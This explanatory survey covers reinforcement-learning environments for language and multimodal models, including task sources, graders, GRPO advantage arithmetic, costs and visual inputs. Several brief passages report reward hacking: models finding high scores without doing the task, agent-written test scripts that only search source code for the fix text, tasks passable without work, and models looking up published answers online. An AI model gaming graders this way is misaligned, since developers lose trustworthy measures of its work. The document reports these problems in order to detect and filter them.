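# Reinforcement-learning environments for language and multimodal models

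## What a training environment is and how a model learns in one

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a rule or a person scores the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the program to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The environment is what the program acts on and the source of the score. A chess program's environment consists of a board, the rules and an opponent. A large language model, a neural network trained to predict text, can learn in an environment as simple as a list of math problems with known answers or as elaborate as a working copy of an office's software.

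Training environments have become a major expense for AI companies. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. Environments are attractive because they let a model learn from the results of its own attempts, whereas ordinary language-model training imitates existing text. However, the training algorithm has only the score to go on, so training misses anything the score leaves out.

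### The loop in CartPole

The standard teaching example is CartPole, a simulated cart on a track with a pole hinged on top. Barto, Sutton and Anderson described the problem in 1983, and Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* documents the version that most people now run. Four numbers make up the *state* at any moment: the cart's position, its velocity, the pole's angle and the speed at which that angle is changing. The program receives all four, so they are also its *observation*. It then takes one of two *actions*, pushing the cart left or right. The simulator computes a small step of physics and returns four new numbers and a *reward* of +1.

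Each attempt starts with the cart and pole almost still, and the cycle repeats until the pole leans more than 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the center, or the attempt reaches its limit of 500 steps. The software reports reaching the step limit separately, as Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage* explains, because a pole still upright at that point has not failed. The total reward is the number of steps the attempt lasted.

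The rule by which the program picks its actions is the *policy*. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes it as π(a | s), the probability of action a in state s. The physics is the transition rule, p(s′ | s, a), which gives the next state. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The program has no instructions for balancing the pole, so at first it pushes at random and the pole soon falls. Some attempts last longer than others, and the algorithm shifts the policy toward the pushes made in the longer attempts.

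CartPole is easy because it gives a reward at every step and the four numbers contain everything needed to predict the next state. Environments for language models often have neither property.

### The same loop around a broken program

Suppose a language model has to fix a calendar library that wrongly treats the year 2100 as a leap year. This job is a *task*, meaning one prompt with its starting state and its own test of success. In SWE-bench, a widely used collection of real bug reports from Python projects, a task of this kind contains the name of the code repository, the exact version that had the bug, a written description of the problem and a set of tests (Kolavi, Tunstall and colleagues, 2026, *The ultimate guide to RL environments*). SWE-bench also includes the known correct solution, called the reference fix or gold patch.

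Before the attempt begins, software copies that version of the code into a *sandbox*, an isolated computer where a careless command can't damage anything outside. The sandbox is often a container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. The model then receives the bug report and a list of tools, such as tools for reading a file, editing it, running a shell command and submitting the finished work.

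A language model produces only text, so it needs a *harness* to turn that text into actions. The harness is the software around the model that offers the tools, runs the model's actions and manages its context (the text the model receives as input). The first action might be a search for the word "leap". The harness finds the command in the model's output, runs it in the sandbox and adds the matching lines to the conversation as the next observation. The model then opens a file, changes a condition and runs the project's tests. When the tests return an error message, the model edits the code again and submits it.

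A *grader* then turns the attempt into a reward. In this example, the grader is a program that runs two groups of tests. Tests that failed because of the bug must now pass, and tests that passed before must still pass. The reward is 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The whole attempt, from prompt to final score, is called a *rollout*, and the language model is called the *policy*.

This kind of grader checks the state of the sandbox and ignores what the model wrote about its own success. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may write at the end of the transcript that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. When no program can check the result, a person or another language model (an LLM judge) can grade it. An LLM judge often uses a rubric, a written list of criteria.

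Unlike in CartPole, the model can't see the full state, which is now every file and running process in the sandbox. It sees only what its commands print, so it has to act on the history of the attempt. For this reason, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines the policy as a function of all earlier observations, actions and rewards. The harness also affects how hard the task is, because a harness that cuts off long error messages gives the model less to work with than one that shows them in full, even when the code and the tests are identical.

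The reward also now comes only once, at the end, which makes it an *outcome reward*. A *step reward* would score the search, the edit or the test run along the way. With an outcome reward, a rollout of forty commands receives a single number, and working out which commands contributed to it is the problem of *credit assignment*.

### One word for things of different sizes

People disagree about how much the word "environment" covers. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) limits it to the states, the actions and the transition rule. The paper treats the reward and the starting position as part of the task, so the same maze can be used for finding the exit or patrolling the corridors. Barber and Denain define the word in much the same way, but they found that usage varies. Some people call a single container with one task an environment, while others use the word for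 a collection of containers with many tasks. Coding environments more often hold one task each because a repository is cheap to prepare, whereas a simulated spreadsheet program is expensive to build and might support hundreds of tasks.

The broad sense of "environment" is the most useful for judging a training result. It includes the actions a model can take, the surroundings that respond to them, and the accompanying tasks and graders. Changing any of these can change what the model learns.

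The loose usage matters most when companies report numbers. Kolavi and colleagues report that Alibaba's Qwen3 model trained on roughly 20 general-domain tasks, its successor for programming on 20,000 parallel environments, and MiniMax's M2.5 on hundreds of thousands of environments. Growth has certainly been fast, but the first figure appears to count kinds of task and the second counts copies running at the same time, so the apparent ten-thousandfold rise is not a reliable measure of it.

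Other terms also vary. Anthropic calls a rollout a trial and its record a transcript or trajectory. It also distinguishes the agent harness, which lets the model act, from the evaluation harness, which runs and scores whole sets of tasks. The grader is called a "rubric" in some software packages and is a "verify" function in another.

### Human preferences and checkable answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) differ in where the reward comes from. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and a separate network called a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they prefer. Its prediction serves as the reward. In RLVR, a program checks the result. Lambert contrasts judging an explanation of opportunity cost, which takes a sense of clarity and helpfulness, with checking the sum of the primes below 20, for which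 the only correct answer is 77. *Tulu 3* (2024), a training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI that introduced the name RLVR, kept the objective of RLHF but replaced the reward model with a verification function. The two methods are easy to combine. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used rules to score mathematics, code and logic, and reward models for general requests. DeepSeek-AI did not use reward models for the reasoning tasks because it had found them prone to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what the task was meant to require. Even for general requests, it used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final round.

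### From scores to changed weights

A model's behavior depends on its weights, the many numbers inside the network, so a score has to become a change in those numbers. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict how well an attempt should go and compares the actual reward with that prediction. *Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which DeepSeek-AI used, does without the second network. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt competes with the others. The *advantage* of attempt i in a group of G attempts is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

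Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Take eight attempts at the calendar bug, of which two pass. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, and their mean is 0.25. Each pass lies 0.75 above the mean and each failure 0.25 below it. The average of the squared distances is (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625) / 8 = 0.1875, and the square root of that, the standard deviation, is 0.433. So each pass gets 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. (Some statistical software divides by seven instead of eight when it averages the squares. The results are then +1.62 and −0.54, a small trap for anyone trying to reproduce a run exactly.)

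The training step then raises the probability of the tokens, the word fragments in which a model writes, in the two passing rollouts and lowers it for those in the six failures, more strongly where the advantage is larger. In the basic version, every token in a rollout has the same advantage. A pointless search in a successful attempt is therefore reinforced as much as the edit that fixed the bug, and only repetition over many rollouts can separate the two. To keep the policy from changing too abruptly, clipping limits how much a single update can gain by changing a token's probability, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model.

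The same arithmetic for other results of eight attempts:

| Passes | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none occurred | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none occurred |

When all eight attempts fail, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The same happens when all eight pass, or when a grader that gives partial credit awards each one 0.6. The standard deviation is then zero too, so Li and colleagues add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero. The model learns nothing about the task from such a group, although the rollouts take as much computation as any others. Only the penalty for drifting can still change the weights.

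This is why task difficulty matters. Lambert reports that many developers test their starting model on each problem beforehand and keep the problems it solves between 20% and 80% of the time. Barber and Denain's interviewees would accept lower rates, down to 2% or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. Whether that is sensible depends on group size. At a pass rate of 2.5%, about 82% of groups of eight rollouts contain no success. With groups of 64, the share falls to about 20%.

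Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. Dividing magnifies rare results. A lone pass among eight attempts gets 2.65 times the weight of a pass in an evenly split group, compared with 1.75 times without the division. Lambert describes this as a bias toward tasks on which nearly all attempts have the same result, and cites a 2025 proposal by Liu and colleagues to drop the division. But he also notes a drawback to dropping it, since a hard problem that the model has just solved for the first time may be exactly the one to learn from. At the bottom of the table, one failure among seven passes gets −2.65, so a test that occasionally fails at random can strongly penalize correct work.

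When DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the experimental predecessor of its R1 model, it sampled 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions at every training step. That came to about 5.3 million rollouts over 10,400 steps.

### Training, testing and making examples

Customers buy environments mainly for reinforcement learning. One start-up employee told Barber and Denain that it accounts for perhaps ten to twenty times as many requests as benchmarking. The same tasks and grader can also be used to evaluate a model, in which case the software records the scores of its attempts without changing its weights. Anthropic recommends several attempts per task even in evaluation, because a model's output varies between runs.

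An environment can also produce examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate selected text. A capable model attempts the tasks, and the developer keeps the successful rollouts as examples. DeepSeek-AI did something similar midway through training R1. According to Lambert, it filtered the outputs of a model that had just gone through reinforcement learning and assembled about 800,000 examples, roughly three quarters of them reasoning problems. Imitation needs only one good rollout per task, whereas GRPO needs a group of rollouts whose scores differ. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore considered fine-tuning more practical when good rollouts are easy to get but a reliable grader is not.

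### From Atari games to shared collections

Most of this machinery is older than language models. The Arcade Learning Environment turned a set of Atari 2600 video games into reinforcement-learning problems, and *OpenAI Gym* (2016) gathered that suite and others behind a common programming interface. Researchers could then switch from CartPole to an Atari game without writing new interface code. Gym called its tasks "environments", which is one source of the present confusion. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), which describes Gym's successor, still names the lack of standard implementations as a common obstacle to research.

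Text adventure games made language part of the exchange between agent and environment. The player types a command, a parser interprets it and the game prints what happens. In Luo and colleagues' terms, the parser plays the same role in the game as gravity and friction do for a simulated robot.

RLHF also began with games. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues had people choose between short clips of Atari play and trained a reward model on the choices. Researchers began applying the method to language models in 2019, and OpenAI used it for InstructGPT and then for ChatGPT. Little of the environment remained by then. As Lambert points out, the standard setup has no state transitions. The model receives a prompt, writes one answer and gets one score, and the next prompt doesn't depend on that answer.

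The next step was to train models by checking their answers. Others had already trained language models on correct solutions, but OpenAI and DeepSeek did so on a far larger scale for o1 in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, mainly with mathematics and code. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with rewards only for correct final answers and for following a prescribed format. A mathematics problem needs hardly more of an environment than RLHF does. To train models to work in a code repository or fill in a spreadsheet, however, developers needed environments that change in response to the model, so they returned to something like Gym.

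From 2025, shared collections of environments grew to meet this demand. By May 2026, Kolavi and colleagues counted more than 4,000 environments on Hugging Face, a site where developers exchange models and data, and several thousand more on the Prime Intellect and OpenReward hubs. No framework has yet become the standard for these environments, as Gym did for an earlier generation. Kolavi and colleagues were able to build the same environment in six software frameworks, but they found no standard protocol between model and environment, and each framework defined an environment differently.

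## Choosing among text, code, terminal and web-search environments

Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL*, a catalog from July 2026, combines 23 public collections totaling about 365,000 tasks. Roughly 198,000 are software-engineering tasks, 28,600 are other command-line tasks, and 137,600 are questions that require web research. The total includes several benchmarks, such as SWE-bench Verified, that developers normally reserve for testing. It excludes programs that generate puzzles, since these have no fixed number of tasks.

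Where a collection's tasks came from is usually a better guide to its usefulness than their subject. The source largely determines how realistic the tasks are, how many there can be, whether the model has already seen the answers (contamination) and how reliably a grader can check the work.

| Source of the tasks | Realism | Supply | Contamination | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program generates puzzles | Low | Unlimited | Unlikely for any particular puzzle | Exact |
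| Issues from software repositories | High | Limited by public code and failed installations | Likely, since the fix is public | The project's tests, which may reject correct fixes |
| Bugs injected into working code | Depends on how the bug arises | Hundreds per repository | Possible, since the original code is public | The project's existing tests |
| A model writes the task | Depends on the source material | Limited mainly by computing costs | Less likely | Tests by the same model, which may share its mistakes |
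| Web-research questions | Fairly high | Large | Possible, and the answer may be online | Usually an LLM judge |

### Puzzles from a generator

*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) introduces 400 hand-built puzzle generators. Each consists of a text template, a program that fills it in at a chosen difficulty level, and a program that checks the answer. For example, the sorting generator produces a random list of numbers for the model to sort in ascending order, with longer lists at higher difficulty levels. Its checker runs an ordinary sorting program on the same list and compares the results.

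Sorting a list doesn't require a language model, but the researchers use it as an exercise, much as schools use long multiplication. They forbid the model to run code so that it has to work through the steps itself.

Some generators can produce problems that the people who wrote them might struggle to solve. A Sudoku generator starts from a completed grid and blanks out some cells. The grader checks only the rows, columns and boxes, so it accepts any valid solution without having to solve the puzzle. Another generator picks a function, differentiates it and gives the model the result to integrate, which is much harder than differentiating.

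Adjustable difficulty also helps avoid groups in which every rollout gets the same score and the model learns nothing. Zeng and colleagues start each generator at level 0 and track accuracy at the highest level in use, h. Once the model has completed a minimum number of rollouts at that level and got at least 90% of them right, h rises by one. The lowest level then becomes h − d + 1, where d is the number of levels in use, so the easiest problems drop out.

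The gains of a model with 1.5 billion weights had leveled off after more than 20,000 GPU hours of reinforcement learning. Training it on all 400 generators raised its average on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing the original training instead raised the average by 0.49 points and used more than three times as much computation.

*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) offers more than 100 generators, from algebra to logic and games. The benefit of training on them can depend heavily on the model. Training on the mathematical generators raised a small Qwen model from 48.5% to 58.2% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. A Llama model of similar size went from 45.1% to 46.2%, with a standard error of about 0.7 points on each score. On the easier GSM8K benchmark, both models gained half a point, well within the noise.

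Most of these puzzles take a single answer. *GLYPHBENCH* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) provides tasks with many steps by rewriting games so that a language model receives the board as a grid of text characters and chooses named actions. In 303 of its more than 360 tasks, an episode lasts at most 512 steps and the total reward stays between −1 and 1, which makes it easier to mix games in one training run.

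The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 100 of the tasks and tested it on Reasoning Gym problems it had not seen. It scored 63.48%, higher than the original model and versions trained on mathematics or code. However, Reasoning Gym has its own games and grid puzzles, so a model trained on games may have an advantage.

GlyphBench also shows that presentation can greatly affect a model's score in a text environment. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, played the survival game Craftax five times in each of three formats. It earned 11.4% of the maximum reward with the character grid, 3.7% with images and 0.3% with the game's original text description. A low score in a text environment may therefore partly reflect a poor description of the scene.

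### Issues mined from repositories

Problems that developers have already solved in software projects can be turned into tasks. On GitHub, the largest host of public code, a developer proposes a change in a *pull request*, often in response to a bug report called an *issue*. If the pull request also contains tests, it supplies nearly everything a task needs: the issue becomes the prompt, the accepted change becomes the reference fix, and the tests become the grader. The calendar bug in the previous section would be a task of this type.

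Code projects don't come with a working installation, and setting one up takes the most work. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, extracted 64,689 candidate tasks from 358 Python projects. To run the tests, they needed the right version of every package each project relied on at the time. They therefore concentrated on 11 projects and spent about 200 hours on manual set-up. This produced 2,438 tasks with 6 terabytes of container images. Almost a third of the tasks came from one project, the data-analysis library pandas.

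Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-rebench V2*, gave the installation to an AI agent and extended the search to 20 programming languages. Their figures show where the candidates go:

| Requirement | Pull requests left |
|---|---|
| None | 29,511,758 |
| Includes tests | 8,593,722 |
| Has a linked issue | 805,598 |
| Comes from a suitable repository | 583,809 |
| Installs, and the fix makes a failing test pass | 41,349 |
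| Three LLM judges find the issue clear | 33,049 |
| Test results agree across three runs | 32,079 |

About one pull request in 920 passes all the filters. The installation and testing stage removes 93% of those that reach it, partly because the agent had only one attempt at each repository. In a separate trial on 103 tasks, giving the agent ten attempts instead of one raised its success rate from 27% to 63%, so the same repositories should contain many more usable tasks. The agent's model calls cost only about $1,900 in total, but the test builds took 26,400 machine hours.

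Alibaba's Qwen team got much further in *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They assigned an agent to each pull request instead of each repository and let it revise its work for up to 100 turns. From about a million candidates, plus some pull requests without issues, they produced 807,693 tasks across more than 52,000 repositories.

Some of that higher yield comes from a different testing standard. Badertdinov and colleagues ran each project's full test suite, whereas the Qwen team's agent could write its own test when the project's tests were awkward to run. Sometimes the agent wrote a script that only searched the source code for the text of the fix. Such a script distinguishes the broken version from the repaired one without running either, so the team added an LLM detector to reject it. They also built an LLM judge of task quality and found the collection about as good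 as the original SWE-rebench, but the judge's verdicts matched human labels only 79% of the time.

Mined tasks are realistic because someone had the problem, but they also inherit the faults of the original record. Badertdinov and colleagues found tests that expected a function name missing from the issue, so a model could fix the bug and still fail. They used a model to flag tasks with this and similar faults. Given three attempts, Gemini 3 Flash solved 34% of a sample of clean tasks and 4% of a sample of flagged ones. Prime Intellect's default version of the collection applies stricter filtering and keeps 6,275 of the 32,079 tasks.

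Contamination is harder to filter out. Prime Intellect describes SWE-rebench V2 as "naturally decontaminated by recency", but its tasks date from 2014 to 2025, so a model trained on public code up to the end of 2025 could have seen every fix. The model may then earn rewards in training for remembering fixes instead of learning to find them.

Neither SWE-Gym nor SWE-rebench V2 comes with a reinforcement-learning result for its full collection. Pan and colleagues used SWE-Gym to fine-tune a Qwen model on 491 successful rollouts, far fewer than the tasks would allow. This supervised training raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 7.0% to 20.6%. Badertdinov and colleagues ran no training with SWE-rebench V2, citing the infrastructure it would have required.

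### Bugs injected into working code

If installation is the bottleneck, it makes sense to install each project once and create many tasks in it. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) did this with 128 Python projects. It changed working code, ran the tests and kept any change that made a passing test fail. A language model then wrote a bug report from the change, one of the failing tests and its error output. The task is to fix the bug, and the original code is the reference fix.

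This produced 50,137 tasks for $1,360, or less than three cents each, and about 20 hours of human work. The price includes written bug reports for only about 10,000 of the tasks. Tasks from the same project share a container image, so the whole collection takes up 295 gigabytes, a twentieth of the space SWE-Gym needs.

The researchers compared several ways of breaking the code. For each one, they fine-tuned the same small model on an equal number of successful rollouts and tested it on SWE-bench Verified:

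| How the bug arises | Candidates that break a test | Cost per candidate | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model inserts a bug on request | 56.0% | 0.38¢ | 5.7% |
| A model rewrites a function from its description | 35.0% | 3.93¢ | 8.8% |
| A program makes random changes, such as deleting a loop | 40.2% | Almost nothing | 8.6% |
| A model undoes an old pull request | 33.8% | 5.53¢ | 9.2% |

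The margins of error are about 1.5 to 1.8 points, so the last three methods are indistinguishable. Asking a model for a bug gives the highest yield in the table but the least useful training material. Making random changes is crude, but it costs almost nothing and did about as well as undoing real pull requests.

In *SWE-at-Scale*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked three experienced engineers whether injected bugs look real. The engineers saw an injected bug beside a real one from the same code and chose the one they would be more likely to meet at work. They chose bugs from rewritten functions up to 51.8% of the time, about the rate expected if they couldn't tell the difference, and bugs inserted on request much less often. The group's own method trains a model on 13,407 real fixes in reverse, so that it learns to turn correct code into faulty code. The engineers chose bugs from the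 best version of this method 61.2% of the time.

A score above 50% must measure how typical a bug looks, since an invented bug can't be more real than one that actually happened. The invented bugs also appear to be harder. Four current models solved 17% to 37% of them, compared with 70% to 97% of the real issues in SWE-bench Verified. However, success rates can also be low because bug reports leave out necessary information. Running the tests confirms that a bug breaks something, but not that its report contains enough information to fix it.

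### Terminal tasks written by models

Much work at the command line, such as setting up a server or sorting through log files, leaves no equivalent of a pull request. Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Endless Terminals*, therefore had a language model write the tasks from scratch. The process has four stages:

1. The model receives a random category, complexity level and scenario, such as a data analyst with a spreadsheet file. It writes an instruction and a hidden list of exact file contents and expected results.
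2. It builds a container and writes tests to confirm that the starting files are in place. If the tests fail, it gets up to three rounds to repair the container.
3. It writes the tests for the finished work, which must fail in the untouched container.
4. OpenAI's o3 model attempts the task 16 times. The task stays in the collection if at least one attempt succeeds.

About half of the candidates fail the last stage, leaving 3,255 tasks. The filter removes impossible tasks, but it also removes any that o3, a model from 2025, could not solve. o3 solved roughly half of the remaining tasks on every attempt. The collection therefore suits small models better than current frontier models, which would have little to learn from it.

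The researchers trained three small models with PPO, using 16 rollouts per task and at most 16 turns per rollout. The reward was 1 if the final tests passed and 0 otherwise.

*SETA* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds tasks from real questions and problems people had worked through on sites such as Stack Overflow and Kaggle. In one example, a beginner asks how to turn the text "Mon Mar 14 16:02:37 GMT 2011" into a date in Java, and a related post explains that Java numbers January as month 0. A model combined the two posts into a larger task, in which a program that should count events per month crashes when it reads the dates. The instructions include a warning that the report may still be wrong after the crash is fixed, so a model that stops at the first successful run could fail.

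A second model built the container, the tests and a reference solution. The tests had to fail before any work was done and pass once the reference solution was applied. These checks can miss a requirement that appears in the tests but not in the instructions, because the same model wrote both the tests and the solution and may have built the same assumption into each. When every rollout on a task failed, another model examined the task for such flaws, and it rejected 94 tasks.

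SETA also adapts existing tasks to the model in training. If the model passes a task more than half the time, a rewriting step adds constraints or edge cases. If it passes less often, the step changes the task's setting or tools. If it never passes but makes some progress, the step simplifies the task. Simplifying tasks raised the median share of tests passed from 6% to 38%. Making tasks harder worked less reliably, as only 60% of the rewrites meant to increase difficulty did so.

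The final collection has 4,567 tasks. Prime Intellect's catalog lists two larger terminal collections, TMax with 14,600 tasks and Terminal-Lego with about 13,800, although Shen and colleagues call this one the largest open collection of its kind.

Shen and colleagues removed the tasks that were too hard for the starting model and trained on a sample of 560 of the rest. They used GRPO and gave partial credit for each test passed, with a bonus of 0.2 for passing them all. Partial credit raised the share of tasks with useful differences between rollouts from 49% to 86%.

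Both groups tested their models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks written by people:

| Training tasks | Model | New tasks from the same generator | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless Terminals | Llama-3.2-3B | 4.0% → 18.2% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| Endless Terminals | Qwen2.5-7B | 10.7% → 53.3% | 2.2% → 3.4% |
| Endless Terminals | Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned beforehand | 42.6% → 59.0% | 1.1% → 6.7% |
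| SETA | Qwen3-8B | – | 3.1% → 10.7% |
| SETA | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | – | 40% → 43.0% |

The second model gained more than 42 points on tasks from the generator it had trained on, but only about one point on tasks that people had written, or roughly one extra task out of 89. The third model repeated the same commands in a loop on 30 of the 77 Terminal-Bench tasks that it never solved in five attempts.

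SETA's headline score of 12% is the best of eight test runs, and the average is the 10.7% in the table. The gain for Qwen3-8B is still large compared with the 1.3-point variation between runs. The gain for DeepSeek-V4-Flash is hardly larger than its variation of 2.5 points, so it's weak evidence that the tasks help a stronger model.

The SETA and Endless Terminals experiments differ in starting model, harness, training method and reward. Any of these could explain the gap in results, so the gap doesn't show that SETA's tasks are better. SETA's result also comes from 560 tasks, so it is little evidence of the value of having 4,567.

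### Questions that need web research

Search tasks are the simplest to package because each consists of a question and a way to score the answer. Prime Intellect's eight search collections range from 830 to nearly 60,000 questions. The largest, PaperSearchQA, covers biomedical research, and an LLM judge compares the model's reply with a list of acceptable answers. WideSeek includes questions that require a complete table, which a program can score cell by cell, penalizing wrong and missing entries.

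In all of these collections except BrowseComp-Plus, the harness has to supply the search tool. This makes the questions easy to reuse with different agents, but a better search engine can raise the score without any change in the model. The live web also changes over time. BrowseComp-Plus comes with its own search tool and a fixed set of documents.

Published questions have another weakness when the model can search the web, because their answers may be online. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that looking up the solution is a common way for models to cheat.

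### What the large counts measure

Developers of large models now report hundreds of thousands of environments. *SWE-Universe*, from Alibaba's Qwen team, reports 807,693 separate tasks. This figure isn't comparable with Alibaba's older count of 20,000 parallel environments, mentioned earlier, because it is the size of a collection, and a model need not have trained on all of it. The team applied the SWE-Universe method to Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which scored 75.3% on SWE-bench Verified.

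The same problem affects MiniMax's figures for a single model, M2.5. The model's launch page reports training in "hundreds of thousands of complex real-world environments". *Forge*, MiniMax's description of the training software, gives more than 100,000 distinct "agent scaffolds and environments", which counts harnesses together with environments. The two statements may well be compatible, but they describe one model and can't show a trend.

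Some companies combine methods. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) lists 90,000 coding tasks with real prompts and 30,000 with synthesized ones.

Experiments that vary only the number of environments are more informative. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes 1,000 model-written environments, each with a database and a set of tools for working with it. Training on 10 of them made the model much worse, probably because it overfit to them. Training on 100 improved the model substantially, and training on 526 improved it further. Zeng and colleagues likewise found that training on more puzzle generators improved results on 50 generators the model had never seen.

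*EnvFactory* (2026) reports diminishing returns from adding tool-use environments, because going from 50 to 75 helped more than going from 75 to 85. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so the second gain should be smaller even if each new environment helped equally.

The variety of tasks matters as well as their number, so a buyer or user should also ask how many distinct repositories or generators the tasks come from. SWE-smith has several hundred tasks per repository, whereas SWE-rebench V2 has about nine. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026), which introduces a collection from 5,200 repositories, attributes SWE-Gym's low variety to its use of only 11.

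### Private tasks and public ones

Many training tasks never appear in a public catalog. Barber and Denain gathered information from 18 people at environment start-ups and AI companies. Several put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, though complex software-engineering tasks occasionally cost $20,000. Contracts often run to six or seven figures per quarter. Two founders independently said that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. Replicas of websites and office software cost about $20,000 to $300,000 each.

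At $200 to $2,000 per task, the $1 billion that Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending would buy 500,000 to 5 million tasks if spent on nothing else. Computing costs are larger. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026, and an estimate by Mechanize, which builds environments, that computation costs about $2,400 for each task used in training. If that estimate is right, training on a bad task can waste more money than the task cost to buy.

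Some buyers pay $1,000 for a task even though SWE-smith makes them for a few cents each, partly because SWE-smith needs a public project with good tests. There is no comparable source of tasks such as filing an expense report or updating customer records, which interviewees saw as a major area of growth. These tasks require people who know the work, and several interviewees said that managing these people and checking their output was harder than finding them. Established data suppliers such as Surge and Mercor can provide large numbers of staff quickly. AI companies are also building more environments themselves, partly to avoid suppliers' margins.

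Confidentiality is another reason to build in-house, since competitors could tell from a list of training tasks what a company is trying to improve. Private tasks can also reduce contamination, because a public task and its reference fix can be copied into the next model's training data. However, owning a task doesn't guarantee this protection. A private task adapted from a public repository still has a public answer, and a task sold non-exclusively may reach several companies.

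Prime Intellect's *Environments Hub* (2025) argues for public environments on the grounds that if good environments remain expensive and closed, open models will fall further behind and outside researchers won't be able to study the questions that large companies consider most important. Prime Intellect has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells computing services to people who use public environments, but its catalog provides some support for it. The company ran the reference fixes in public collections, found broken containers and tasks that a model could pass without doing anything, and published the list of tasks it had removed. Outsiders can't do this with a private collection, so they have to rely on the seller's or developer's checks.

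Public tasks are usually the sensible starting point for a research group, because others can inspect them and repeat the training. Keeping tasks private matters most in testing, where a leaked answer inflates the score. A group that can afford only a few hundred new tasks will probably get more from them by using them only for testing.

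## Environments for images, screens and audio

A model that takes images or audio as input learns in the same loop as a text model, but it must first identify what the observation contains. This can greatly reduce performance. In the Craftax test described earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol earned about three times as much reward when given a grid of characters as when given images.

### How pictures and sound reach the model

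A language model works on tokens, so a second neural network, the *encoder*, turns an image or a sound into a series of vectors (lists of numbers) that the model can process alongside text. *When Synthetic Speech Is All You Have* (Kumar, Labrak and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple arrangement for speech. A ready-made encoder converts the recording into vectors, and a small network called a projector shortens the series by a factor of five and puts it into a form the language model can use. Training changes only the projector and a small set of weights added to the language model.

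An image encoder typically cuts a picture into small squares. If each token covers 28 by 28 pixels, a screenshot of 1,280 by 720 pixels takes about 1,200 tokens, and a task with 200 screenshots takes about 240,000 before the model writes anything. One minute of video at the same size and two frames per second would take about 144,000.

Dropping old images saves context, but it can keep a model from learning some tasks. Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) used *Gym-V*, a platform of 179 visual environments, to train a model on four games, with and without the last few images and actions in its context. In Sokoban, where a box pushed into a corner stays there, the model barely improved when it saw only the current image. In FrozenLake, a small maze with holes in the ice, it eventually did almost as well without the history.

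The policy does not produce the tokens of a screenshot, so the training software has to *mask* them, which means leaving them out of the update. In *VAGEN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on five visual tasks. The average score with PPO was 0.26 without masking and 0.55 with masking and a separate advantage for each turn. The same rule applies to text that a tool returns. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) recommends building the mask while assembling the rollout, and stopping the run if the mask leaves no tokens to train on.

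### One reward for seeing and reasoning

A model that misreads a chart gets the same score of zero as a model that reads it correctly and then makes an arithmetic mistake. Neither the training algorithm nor a researcher who looks only at the score can distinguish these failures.

One way to separate perception from reasoning is to give the model a written description along with the image. Meng and colleagues did this in four environments, and the captions improved learning in all of them. The effect was largest in a longest-path task, where the model made little progress with the image alone but quickly came close to the maximum reward with a caption. The model could evidently learn the reasoning, so its main difficulty was extracting the layout from the image. Captions are mostly useful for diagnosis, however, because a model trained with them may still interpret images poorly without them.

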